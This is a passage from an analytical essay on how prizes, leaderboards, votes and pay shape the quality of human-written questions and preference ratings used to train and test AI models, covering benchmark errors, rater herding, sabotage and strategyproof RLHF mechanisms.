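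FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has had similar trouble. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI's update the following month addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Expert vetting evidently misses many errors when each problem takes hours to solve. But FrontierMath can't serve as a control group for the effect of prizes, because its writers were also trying to produce exceptionally difficult problems.

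Measuring the effect of the prizes would require checking the questions before any were filtered out. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam covered only questions that the models had got wrong and reviewers had approved, so they give no information about the other 57,000 or so attempts. An experiment could randomly offer some experts a flat fee and others a prize for each question a model gets wrong, then have specialists solve every submission before filtering. A larger share of wrong answer keys in the prize group would show that the prizes were responsible. If the shares were equal but the questions that passed the filter still had many errors, the filter would be responsible.

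### Paying for soundness as well

A collector doesn't have to wait for that experiment before changing what it pays for. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted multiple-choice questions that only someone who had read a whole story or article could answer. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, and paid them $12.50 for ten questions on a text. A writer earned another $1.20 for each question that met all of these conditions:

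- most people who read the whole text chose the writer's answer;
- most of them also judged the question answerable and unambiguous;
- most people who had only 45 seconds to search the text got it wrong.

The writers earned the bonus on 42% of their questions, and their pay averaged $21.05 an hour. If a question's answer key was wrong, the hurried readers would easily be marked wrong, but the careful readers would choose a different answer from the key, and the writer would lose the bonus.

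The researchers used hurried people instead of an AI model partly because the models of the time did so badly on these texts that writers could have learned little about a question's difficulty from a model's failure. They also worried that questions chosen to defeat one model would be less useful for testing others. The hurried readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to try.

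Of all the questions, 88.4% passed the checks for a clear answer, and about half of those were hard, meaning that the hurried readers had gotten them wrong. When new people answered a sample without a time limit, their majority answer matched the answer key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of that gap must reflect real difficulty, but some may be a milder form of the filter effect, because hurried readers also fail on questions with a bad key.

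Another weakness was that the careful readers' pay discouraged them from reporting ambiguous questions. They earned 50 cents whenever their answer and their verdict on the question's clarity both matched the majority's, and individual readers judged well over 90% of questions clear. Paying doctors for agreement similarly discourages them from reporting a rare omission.

Checks like these could greatly improve a test written by experts. Suppose three specialists independently examine each of the 145 surviving questions in the example above, and each specialist recognises a wrong answer key 80% of the time and confirms a correct one 90% of the time. A majority vote would then reject about 90% of the bad questions and accept 97% of the sound ones, leaving roughly 5 bad questions and 92 sound ones. The share with a wrong key would fall from 34% to 5%.

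Writers might still have little reason to be careful. Models get a sound question wrong 10% of the time and the specialists usually approve it, so it earns the bonus 9.7% of the time. Models are always marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key, and the specialists let it through 10.4% of the time. Careless questions would pay slightly better, and they are quicker to write. As models improve, the specialists have to be more reliable for careful writing to pay better.

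Pang and colleagues had less of this problem because sound questions often earned their bonus. They also dropped two writers whose questions did badly on both difficulty and soundness. If models rarely get the questions wrong, a collector could pay a decent fee for every sound question and keep the bonus for difficulty small. The collector could also remove writers who often submit wrong answers, however hard their questions are.

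Checking is much more expensive when it requires rare expertise. Anyone who reads a story carefully can check a question about it, and QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, including the ones the researchers threw away. If two specialists each spent five hours checking each question at $100 an hour, 2,500 questions would cost $2.5 million, five times the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam. A collector could save money by asking writers how sure they are and checking the doubtful answers first. But it would need to reward candour, for example with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which writers expect to earn the most by stating how likely they think they are to be right.

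Another way to save money is to collect questions that are easy to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that accompanies Google DeepMind's contest. Its tasks are simple for people and surprising for a model to fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The filter effect could be severe here, because the five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If models solve 97% of sound questions and only 1% of submissions have a wrong answer key, a quarter of the questions they appear to fail will have a wrong key. But almost anyone can find those errors, for example by counting the mugs in the picture.

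## Experts performing for their peers

For many contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, the most likely reward was co-authorship, which is valuable mainly because colleagues notice it. Suppose the doctor in the warfarin example sees the patient's question on a public forum where she posts under her own name. She could write three sentences telling the patient to go to an emergency department, which is the best advice but also what any junior doctor would say. If she wants other doctors to admire her, she might add a page on how warfarin interacts with painkillers. She might also skip the question for one that more people are reading, or read the other replies before taking a position.

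### A staff contest at Databricks

In early 2023 the software company Databricks wanted demonstrations for training a model that businesses could use freely. Existing collections contained text from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's terms forbid using that text to build competing models, so Databricks asked its 5,000 or so employees to write the demonstrations. They were busy, so the company announced a contest with a prize for the top 20 contributors and posted a leaderboard every night, according to *Free Dolly* (2023), a Japanese translation of its announcement. The organisers had doubted they would get 10,000 prompts and answers. They got more than 15,000 in a week and used them to train Dolly 2.0.

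The contest evidently produced a lot of text, but its effect on quality is harder to judge. In its notes on the dataset, Databricks says it kept the instructions short so that people would finish more tasks, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance" with a detailed standard. Halfway through, employees could start answering each other's questions, and the company told them to pick only ones they could be expected to get right. That should reduce mistakes, but it also leaves the hardest questions unanswered, and anyone trying to reach the top 20 would prefer easy ones anyway. Databricks later deleted entries in which the answer merely repeated the instruction, which could have been mistakes or attempts to inflate someone's total.

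The contest also drew on an unusual group of people. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that his staff were mostly male and included "very few doctors, very few musicians" (*Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). Since the whole company worked under the same contest, nobody can say how the answers would have differed without the leaderboard.

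### Points for approval at OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from the same year, tied recognition more closely to other people's opinions. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers earned points for each task, and the site ranked them on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing a reply as the assistant earned more points than writing a question because it took more work. Many of the points for a reply came later, if other volunteers ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if others voted it down.

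A doctor who wants to climb this leaderboard has to write replies that the other volunteers will like. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. If few of them can check a medical answer, she gains more from a fluent, confident reply than from a correct but awkward one. To prevent this, the guidelines instructed people to research the facts and not to rank replies by length. They also instructed writers to be concise, but the page where volunteers typed their replies had a progress bar designed to encourage longer ones.

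Volunteers still chose the tasks they enjoyed, despite the points. So many wanted to write opening questions that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 consisted of a single question that the lottery had not yet selected. A small number of very active users also wrote a large share of the material, so the dataset reflects their tastes more than other volunteers'.

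Models trained on this data improved less consistently than OpenAI's had. After reinforcement learning, one model was rated higher than a version trained only to imitate in head-to-head chatbot comparisons (1068 against 979), but it scored lower on a programming test (15% against 20%). Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly because their volunteers ranked replies written by people, while OpenAI's contractors ranked replies written by the model being trained. The weak results therefore aren't good evidence against the leaderboard.

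### Comparisons taken from public votes

Some collectors extract comparisons from votes people have already cast instead of asking anyone for new ones. Researchers at Stanford did this with Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down and everyone can see the score. Their dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, law and medicine.

Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them. The researchers therefore used a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. For example, a comment posted at noon with 60 points would be recorded as better than one posted at nine that morning with 40. If the scores were reversed, the pair would be left out. Researchers still use these comparisons, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

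People who write on Reddit gain recognition by pleasing whoever votes. The same is true on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where votes count toward an author's public reputation score. The Stanford researchers warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual, since most comments cite no sources. They make an exception for the history forum, where moderators expect citations.

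Votes also reflect preferences that are hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared votes with the decisions of gatekeepers, such as an editor who accepts a paper, and with experts' picks of the best work. Their data included answers from Stack Exchange's programming and mathematics sites. They tried to predict each kind of judgment from written criteria and simple programs, and separately with a model trained on the texts. Relative to the trained model, the written criteria did worst at predicting votes and best at predicting experts' picks. A rubric therefore can't fully replace votes, but a collector who trains a model on votes will find it hard to say exactly what the model has learned.

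### What one early vote does

Public scores influence later voters. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this on a news site similar to Reddit, in an experiment published in Science in 2013. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an early up-vote and others an early down-vote. MIT News reports that comments with the extra up-vote were 32% more likely to get an up-vote from the next viewer, and that their final ratings were 25% higher on average. An early down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also prompted other people to correct it, and the two effects cancelled out.

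The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology or general news. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence that the up-vote had attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that at least some people had changed their opinions.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit itself, with partly different results.

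| One random early vote | Average change in final score |
|---|---|
| Up-vote, comments on the first site | +25% |
| Down-vote, comments on the first site | no lasting change |
| Up-vote, Reddit posts | +11% |
| Down-vote, Reddit posts | −5% |
| Up-vote, Reddit comments | no clear change |
| Down-vote, Reddit comments | −37% |

Reddit uses scores to rank comments, and by default it displays only the top 200. An early down-vote can push a comment out of view before anyone can offset the vote. That may explain why down-votes did so much more damage there.

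Stanford's rule removes the advantage of being posted first, but a lucky early vote can still inflate an answer's score. Suppose the short warfarin answer appears first and reaches 44 points. The long answer, posted an hour later, would have reached 40, but an early up-vote raises its score by a quarter, to 50. The dataset then records the long answer as better. The researchers acknowledge that people voting independently might have reached different verdicts. They also suggest training only on pairs where one score is at least double the other, which would exclude this one.

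Experts may be less swayed by other people's ratings. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment with a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that people follow ratings less when they have other information about quality. A doctor reading a medical answer has such information, but most of the other voters don't.

### Why experts copy one another

An expert whose colleagues will judge her by her answer has more to gain from siding with the majority than a voter on Reddit does. The best-known account of this is *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. It describes managers who make the same kind of decision one after another, each hoping to look able. Able managers tend to notice the same things, so they tend to make the same mistakes, while the others respond to noise. A mistake therefore hurts a manager's reputation less if others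 made it too.

The same argument applies to two doctors who answer a medical question one after the other. In this illustration, half of all doctors are good. Good doctors all reach the same conclusion, which is right 80% of the time, while poor doctors effectively toss a coin. No doctor knows which kind she is. Their colleagues later learn the correct answer and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the second doctor is good.

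| The second doctor's answer | Chance that she is good, in her colleagues' eyes |
|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first doctor's | 65% |
| Right, but different | 53% |
| Wrong, but the same | 46% |
| Wrong, and different | 13% |

Suppose the first doctor has chosen B and the second privately thinks A is better. She has no reason to trust her own judgment more than his, so each answer is equally likely to be right. Her colleagues will on average give her a 33% chance of being good if she answers honestly, and 56% if she copies him. Colleagues who realise that she is copying will stop giving her credit for agreeing, but by then the collector has lost her opinion. Two honest doctors who agree are right 74% of the time. If the second always copies the first, their shared answer is right only 65% of the time, the same as one doctor's.

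This depends on good doctors making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, colleagues who knew the correct answer would learn nothing more about the second doctor from whether the first agreed with her. The second doctor also has to see the first one's answer, which the person collecting the data can prevent.

### When a bold answer pays better

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) that forecasters who want to look good can shift their forecasts toward the consensus or away from it. Suppose most economists expect growth of 2%, and one economist's own analysis points to 4%. If she thinks both figures are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%.

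First suppose that she wants clients to think her analysis is good. They assume that she forecasts honestly, so they infer from her forecast what her analysis showed, and they will later compare that with actual growth. Her best guess for growth is 3%, so she wants them to infer that her analysis pointed to 3%. She therefore publishes 2.5%, the forecast she would honestly have made if it had. Her wish to look well informed has moved her forecast towards the consensus. Clients who realize this can't correct for it by adding half a point, because she would then have a reason to shade her forecast again. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasts end up vaguer rather than consistently too cautious.

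A prize for the best forecast has the opposite effect. Suppose forecasters must choose between a boom and a slump, and those who are right will share $1,000. Our economist thinks a boom has a 60% chance, but 79 others have already chosen it and only 19 have chosen a slump. Choosing the boom would earn her $7.50 on average (0.6 × $1,000/80), while choosing the slump would earn her $20 (0.4 × $1,000/20). She would make more money on average by predicting the slump, although she thinks it is less likely.

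Surveys of economic forecasters offer a rough test, because some print the forecasters' names and others don't. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) studied a survey in Business Week, which named its forecasters, and found that as they grew older and more established, their forecasts strayed further from the consensus and became less accurate. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia looked for the same pattern in the bank's own survey, which doesn't reveal who made which forecast, and didn't find it. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) used another survey that printed names, and found that forecasters departed most from the consensus when their employers had most to gain from publicity.

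These results suggest that newcomers, who could lose their careers by being wrong alone, stay close to the other forecasts, while forecasters with established reputations can risk standing out. But nobody assigned forecasters to the surveys at random, and the surveys may differ in more than whether they print names.

Experts also benefit from being bold only if their audience eventually finds out who was right. Growth figures are published within a year or so, but most comparisons of chatbot answers are never checked against a known result, so colleagues will probably judge a rater by whether she agrees with them. A collector that has an answer key and gives a prize to the top few, as in a contest for hard questions, should expect risky entries instead.

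### Voting without an audience

Arena, the public site where people choose between two models' answers, removes most of these motives. Visitors don't know which models they are comparing until they have voted, and they have no colleagues to impress. But their standards still change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

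The same voters became harsher over time, as far as internet addresses can identify them, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters had apparently got used to better models, as neither harder questions nor changes to the site explained the trend. Their choices between two answers were more stable, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. A collector that asks whether an answer is good enough should therefore keep showing its raters answers from some unchanged models, to measure how far the raters' standards have moved. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's results using votes on other unchanged models, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

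Voting in private doesn't make people check answers either. *Search Arena* (2025) found that on a version of the site for models that search the web, people preferred answers that cited more sources. Voters can count citations in a second, but opening them takes minutes. Arena's rankings are also less informative about closely related models than about models in general. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the order of the models was robust, but that the odds implied by the rankings were too close to even for two versions of the same model. To learn whether its new version beats the old one, a company would do better to collect a few hundred direct votes between them.

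The companies whose models Arena ranks do have an audience. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, who all preferred leaderboards based on human votes to fixed tests, though they had doubts about both. One brought up Meta, which had tested many private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4 and then entered a chat-tuned version that differed substantially from the public one. Even if the voters were honest, they were judging a model that the public couldn't download. Organised attempts to steer a model through its voters are a separate problem.

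### Whether recognition makes people careful

Santy and colleagues, who argue that pay can crowd out interest, view recognition much more favorably. They point out that some of the best material people have written for free is on Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software projects, where the rewards are badges, reputation and a sense of belonging. In their view, people who write there would do it anyway, so the text reflects real interest, which paid work often doesn't.

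More than 95% of the OpenAssistant volunteers surveyed were glad they had taken part, although 41% found the tasks repetitive, and the survey mainly reached people who were still active in the project's chat group. *RSI Arena* (2026), a voting site that invited visitors to compare models at a research conference and online, gives a more direct measure of how careful volunteers are. Its visitors passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. But only 1,291 of their 1,685 ordinary votes passed the organisers' other checks, which included whether the voter had time to read both answers. Volunteers who easily notice an absurd answer may still skim two plausible ones.

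None of these examples shows whether recognition changes how people work or attracts people who already work that way. Wikipedia's editors may be careful because other editors will see their work, or because careful people like editing encyclopedias.

An experiment could test whether a public leaderboard makes doctors' ratings more accurate or just attracts doctors who are already more accurate. A collector could ask 400 doctors whether they would rather rate answers for a fee or for a place on the leaderboard, then assign the rewards by coin toss regardless of preference. Specialists would check the ratings without knowing which reward each doctor had received. If doctors who preferred the leaderboard were more accurate when assigned to it than those assigned the fee, the leaderboard would be improving their work. If they were equally accurate under either reward, but more accurate than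 the other doctors, their preference would only help the collector decide whom to recruit.

A third group could get their names on the published dataset, with no leaderboard and no record of who gave which rating. Their colleagues would still give them credit for taking part, but no single answer could make them look clever or foolish.

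## Raters who want to change what the model does

A contractor who has trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst output to sabotage the training. At other times they ignored the outputs and chose at random. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

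Other raters may want to steer a model instead of spoiling it. A doctor might want a medical chatbot to recommend her employer's clinics or take her side on abortion.

The contractor is probably right that one saboteur changes little. If careful doctors choose the better warfarin answer, A, with probability p, and a share s of doctors always click the opposite of what they think, then

P(report A) = 1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2)

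Suppose honest doctors click the better answer, A, 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and 5% of the doctors sabotage the data by clicking the answer they think is worse. A then gets 86% of the clicks. If the same 5% clicked at random, A would get 88%. Each saboteur therefore lowers A's share as much as two doctors who guess, but the worse answer wins only if more than half of the doctors are saboteurs.

Gold questions would also expose a rater who always picks the worst answer. They would be much less useful against a doctor who rates honestly on every subject except abortion, unless some of them were about abortion. Questions on that subject may have no agreed answer.

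### How common it is

The case of one anonymous contractor shows that sabotage happens. Nobody appears to have measured how many raters sabotage their work or slant their answers to steer a model. The closest evidence is about experts who withhold knowledge from systems that could replace them.

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers one of two videos about what AI can do at work. Only one explained that employers can train AI on records of their staff. Workers who saw that video said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. They were only stating their intentions, but a later version of the study offered its 971 participants money. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of the informed group turned down a $10 bonus for letting their survey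 answers be used, compared with 25% of the others.

Those people refused openly, so a collector would know whose data it lacked. It is harder to notice when an expert takes the fee but leaves out her best trick. In a two-period model by Cullen and colleagues, she has a reason to do this because what she reveals in the first period trains an AI system that lets her employer manage without her in the second, which lowers her wage. That reason is weaker for a doctor on a month's contract with a laboratory that was never going to employ her afterwards. It is weaker still if other doctors know the same trick, because the model will learn it from them even if she withholds it.

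Surveys outside AI training suggest that many people feel this temptation. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) describes a survey of 4,000 office workers by the consultancy Adaptavist, in which 35% said they were guarding knowledge to protect their jobs and 38% were reluctant to train others in their strengths. But they were talking about colleagues, and guarding knowledge is very different from giving false answers. Some employees now have a more direct reason to be tempted. According to an opinion piece, Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise* (2026), Meta told thousands of American staff in spring 2026 that it would record their clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. It laid off 8,000 people in May and gave AI as the reason.

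### Exaggerating to move an average

A rater who wants to steer a model can exaggerate what she thinks. Suppose five doctors each rate how cautious a medical chatbot should be, from 0 (reassure everyone) to 10 (send everyone to hospital), and the collector trains the chatbot to match their average.

| | Scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 5 |
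| The doctor who wants 7 says 10 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
| The doctor who wants 7 says 0 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.6 | 4 |

She can pull the average towards the 7 she wants by saying 10, but this doesn't change the median, the middle score. She can move the median only by reporting a score below 5, which makes the chatbot less cautious and leaves her worse off. So she has no reason to lie under a median, as long as she always prefers a result closer to her own ideal.

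The other doctors can exaggerate too. If all five exaggerate for as long as it helps them, the scores become 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The average is 5 again, but the collector now believes that its doctors disagree strongly.

Raters can exaggerate a preference even when they only choose between two answers, because a reward model infers the strength of a preference from its consistency. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a doctor who picks the more cautious answer 73% of the time appears to value it one point more than the alternative. If she picks it 95% of the time, she appears to value it about three points more. She can therefore triple her apparent preference by picking the cautious answer in pairs where she actually prefers the other one.

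### What one strategic rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) works out how much damage raters can cause by misreporting their preferences. In its model, k raters each compare a fixed set of n pairs of answers. Each rater has her own reward function, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as caution or clarity. An honest rater chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights. A strategic rater chooses as if she had other weights, which she picks to bring the finished model closer to what she wants. The collector wants the model with the highest average value to all the raters, who are assumed to represent the public.

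A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever data the others submit,

E[value of the model to her | she reports her true weights] ≥ E[value of the model to her | she reports any other weights]

Existing methods fail this test, as Kleine Buening and colleagues prove with a small example. One doctor cares only about caution and another only about clarity (the labels are illustrative). Style A scores 0.5 on both, while Style B scores 0.75 on caution and 0 on clarity. The method adds up the doctors' values and picks the style with the higher total, here Style A.

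| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first doctor | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second doctor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.0** | 0.75 |
| Value the first doctor reports if she pretends to dislike clarity | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her false report | 0.5 | **0.75** |

The first doctor gets style B by pretending to dislike clarity. This is worth 0.75 to her, compared with 0.5 if she answers honestly, and leaves the second doctor with nothing. Raters can similarly manipulate a rival method that prioritizes the worst-off rater.

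Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. Their construction works like this example. Suppose ten doctors each value style A at 1 point and style B at nothing, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. Style B also uses a lot of bullet points, which none of them cares about. The eleventh doctor pretends to like bullet points so much that B appears to be worth 10.1 points to her. That exceeds A's total of 10, so the method picks B, and the group's true total falls from 10 points to 0.01.

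This worst case requires a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and lets one person report preferences ten times as strong as anyone else's. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers trained one reward model on everyone's ratings. If their roughly 40 contractors had done equal amounts of work, each would have supplied 2.5% of the data, however strongly they felt. That share would matter little where raters agree, but it could decide a question on which the others are evenly split. A contractor who rated most of the conversations about abortion would have had much more influence on that topic.

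Combining many raters' clicks doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF combines preferences much like a Borda count, an election in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they like that rival. A rater can do the same by rejecting the strongest rival to their favourite kind of answer whenever it appears.

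### The price of making lies useless

Some training methods ensure that no rater can ever gain by lying, but their worst-case results are very bad. The reason is a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, then the voting rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

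Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this result to RLHF by treating an election as a training problem. Each candidate becomes something the model could do, and each voter becomes a rater who values her first choice at 1 point, her second at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. The option the training method picks wins the election. If no rater can gain by lying to the method, then no voter can gain by lying in the election. The method must therefore have the same limits as such an election, and either follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose from only two options.

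Suppose one of ten doctors is the dictator, whose favourite the method always picks. That option is worth 1 point to the dictator and almost nothing to the other nine doctors, so the total is about 1 point. The other nine share a different favourite, worth 1 point to each of them and nearly 1 to the dictator, so picking it would have given a total of almost 10. In general, with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total. More data doesn't help, because the loss doesn't come from estimation error.

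Picking the dictator by lottery doesn't help either. Suppose each of the ten doctors has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 points to each. This compromise is worth 9.9 points in total, but a lottery among favourites never selects it and yields a total of about 1 point. A method that looked for the compromise would give each doctor a reason to call it worthless, in the hope of getting her own favourite instead.

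For a panel of 40 raters, the guarantee is a fortieth of the best possible result. Real panels would rarely do that badly. Nearly all doctors want a chatbot to tell a bleeding patient to go to hospital, and where raters agree, letting one of them decide still picks the right model. The theorem matters for subjects on which raters want opposite things, which is also where they have the most reason to lie.

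### Taking medians of what people seem to want

The median escaped the theorem in the caution example because the doctors' preferences had a simple shape, with each wanting a result as close as possible to one point on a line. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features at once. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, works as follows:

1. For each rater separately, find the weights that make her clicks most probable.
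2. Around these weights, mark out the range of other weights that her clicks don't rule out. The more pairs she has compared, the smaller the range.
3. Take one plausible set of weights from each rater and find the median weight for caution, then for clarity, and so on. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a whole set of possible medians.
4. Score each model the collector could train by the possible median that makes it look worst.
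5. Train the model whose worst score is highest.

Step 3 keeps the doctor who loves bullet points from raising their weight. The other ten give bullet points a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever she claims. The pessimism in steps 4 and 5 keeps the algorithm from choosing a model that looks good only because there is little data about it.

If the collector knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be the best policy for every rater. Because it has to estimate them from clicks, a small reason to lie remains. With high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most

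constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and κ (kappa) is small if her pairs cover everything the model might end up doing. The bound halves when she compares four times as many pairs. It also depends on pairs about behaviour that no sensible model would show, since a liar might push the model there.

The resulting model approaches the best one as raters and comparisons increase, but the number of comparisons needed rises quickly. One part of the bound on the model's shortfall shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of raters, while another scales as k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each rater. A collector that doubles its raters therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing.

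The assumptions are also demanding. The raters' values must be weighted sums of features that the collector already knows, and the model must be able to adjust each feature independently, so that it could be as thorough and as brief as possible at the same time. Under that second assumption, the best model pushes every feature to one extreme, determined only by the sign of the median weight. If six doctors out of eleven would like slightly more caution and five would strongly prefer less, the chatbot becomes as cautious as it can be. Ignoring how strongly raters feel makes exaggeration useless, but it also lets the slight preference of the six doctors override the strong preference of the other five.

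Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test any of this on people or on a language model. The median also protects against one liar at a time, so it offers little defence if a campaign group signs up most of the raters or one person opens enough accounts.

### Charging people for their influence

Economists also discourage exaggeration by charging people for its effect on everyone else. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this approach in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* to groups that share the cost of one model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialties. Each group reports its size and preferences, and the provider trains the model that maximises the groups' total value, minus a penalty for differing from the original model. They show that without charges, nearly every group could gain by claiming to value its least favourite answers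 even less than it does.

Their charge for group i is

(the others' total value if the provider trains without i) − (the others' total value if it trains with i)

with the drift penalty counted on both sides. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose two hospitals together value style A at 5 points more than style B, and a third values B at 4 points more than A. If all are honest, the provider picks A and the third hospital pays nothing. If the third hospital claims that B is worth 6 points more to it, the provider picks B and charges it 5, the amount the others have lost. It has paid 5 points for something worth 4. Had B really been worth 6, it would have paid 5 and come out ahead, and B would have been the right choice.

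This avoids the 1/k problem, because the provider can still pick the model with the highest total. Sun and colleagues tried it with Llama-2 7B, an open language model from Meta, and two simulated groups, one favoring harmless answers and the other funny ones. In a second test, one group favored faithful summaries and the other good ones. In every setting, exaggerating got a group a better model, but the charge always rose enough that the group would have been better off being honest. However, the groups were reward models, and the researchers tried only two simple ways of lying. Nobody knows whether a hospital's managers would understand the charge well enough to stop exaggerating.

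Calculating the charges also requires one extra training run per group, with that group's input left out, so ten hospitals would need eleven runs in total. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing against versions of the model saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation but loses the strict guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges.

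Charging people for influence over the model suits customers better than paid contributors. A data collector could hardly bill a doctor it pays $100 an hour, although it could deduct the charge from her fee. Wealthier people could also afford influence more easily, which is a concern when the question is what a chatbot should say about abortion.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Influence itself can serve as the reward. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have raters state the probability that answer A will turn out to be preferred. The system averages these reports, giving each rater a weight, and updates the model. It then learns from customers which answer they really preferred, and adjusts each weight:

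new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and α sets how harshly the system penalizes errors.

If a doctor thinks A has a 70% chance of being preferred, her expected squared error is 0.21 if she says 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12, and by the end the honest doctor can expect about three times the weight of an equally well-informed one who always exaggerates. The system's average error also approaches that of the best single rater, which a plain average doesn't achieve.

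The method depends on Hao and Duan's assumption that raters want as much weight as possible over the whole period. A doctor with a political aim, who wants weight in order to use it, could rate honestly for 99 rounds and then lie in the one that matters to her, when her ratings count most. The same assumption leads Hao and Duan to conclude that the median is not truthful, a different conclusion from Kleine Buening and colleagues'. Hao and Duan's raters want their own number to be selected, so they report numbers close to a common figure, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' raters care only about the resulting model.

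The system also has to find out which raters were right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the idea to traffic reports, which a navigation company can later check against road sensors, but say such checks are unavailable for generic crowd work. Customers' reactions are a poor substitute, because if most patients prefer a friendly page of advice to being told to go to hospital, the system will give less weight to the doctors who favored sending them to hospital. The 2024 simulation avoided this problem by generating both the raters' preferences and the outcomes at random.

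### Asking for agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, deals with motivated raters every day. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Many have strong political views and would happily approve any note that embarrasses the other side, so X doesn't simply count votes. It fits a formula to everyone's past ratings:

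predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The system infers raters' leanings from who tends to disagree with whom. If one camp rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the last term accounts for the ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X displays notes whose helpfulness score passes a threshold, which usually requires approval from people who normally disagree.

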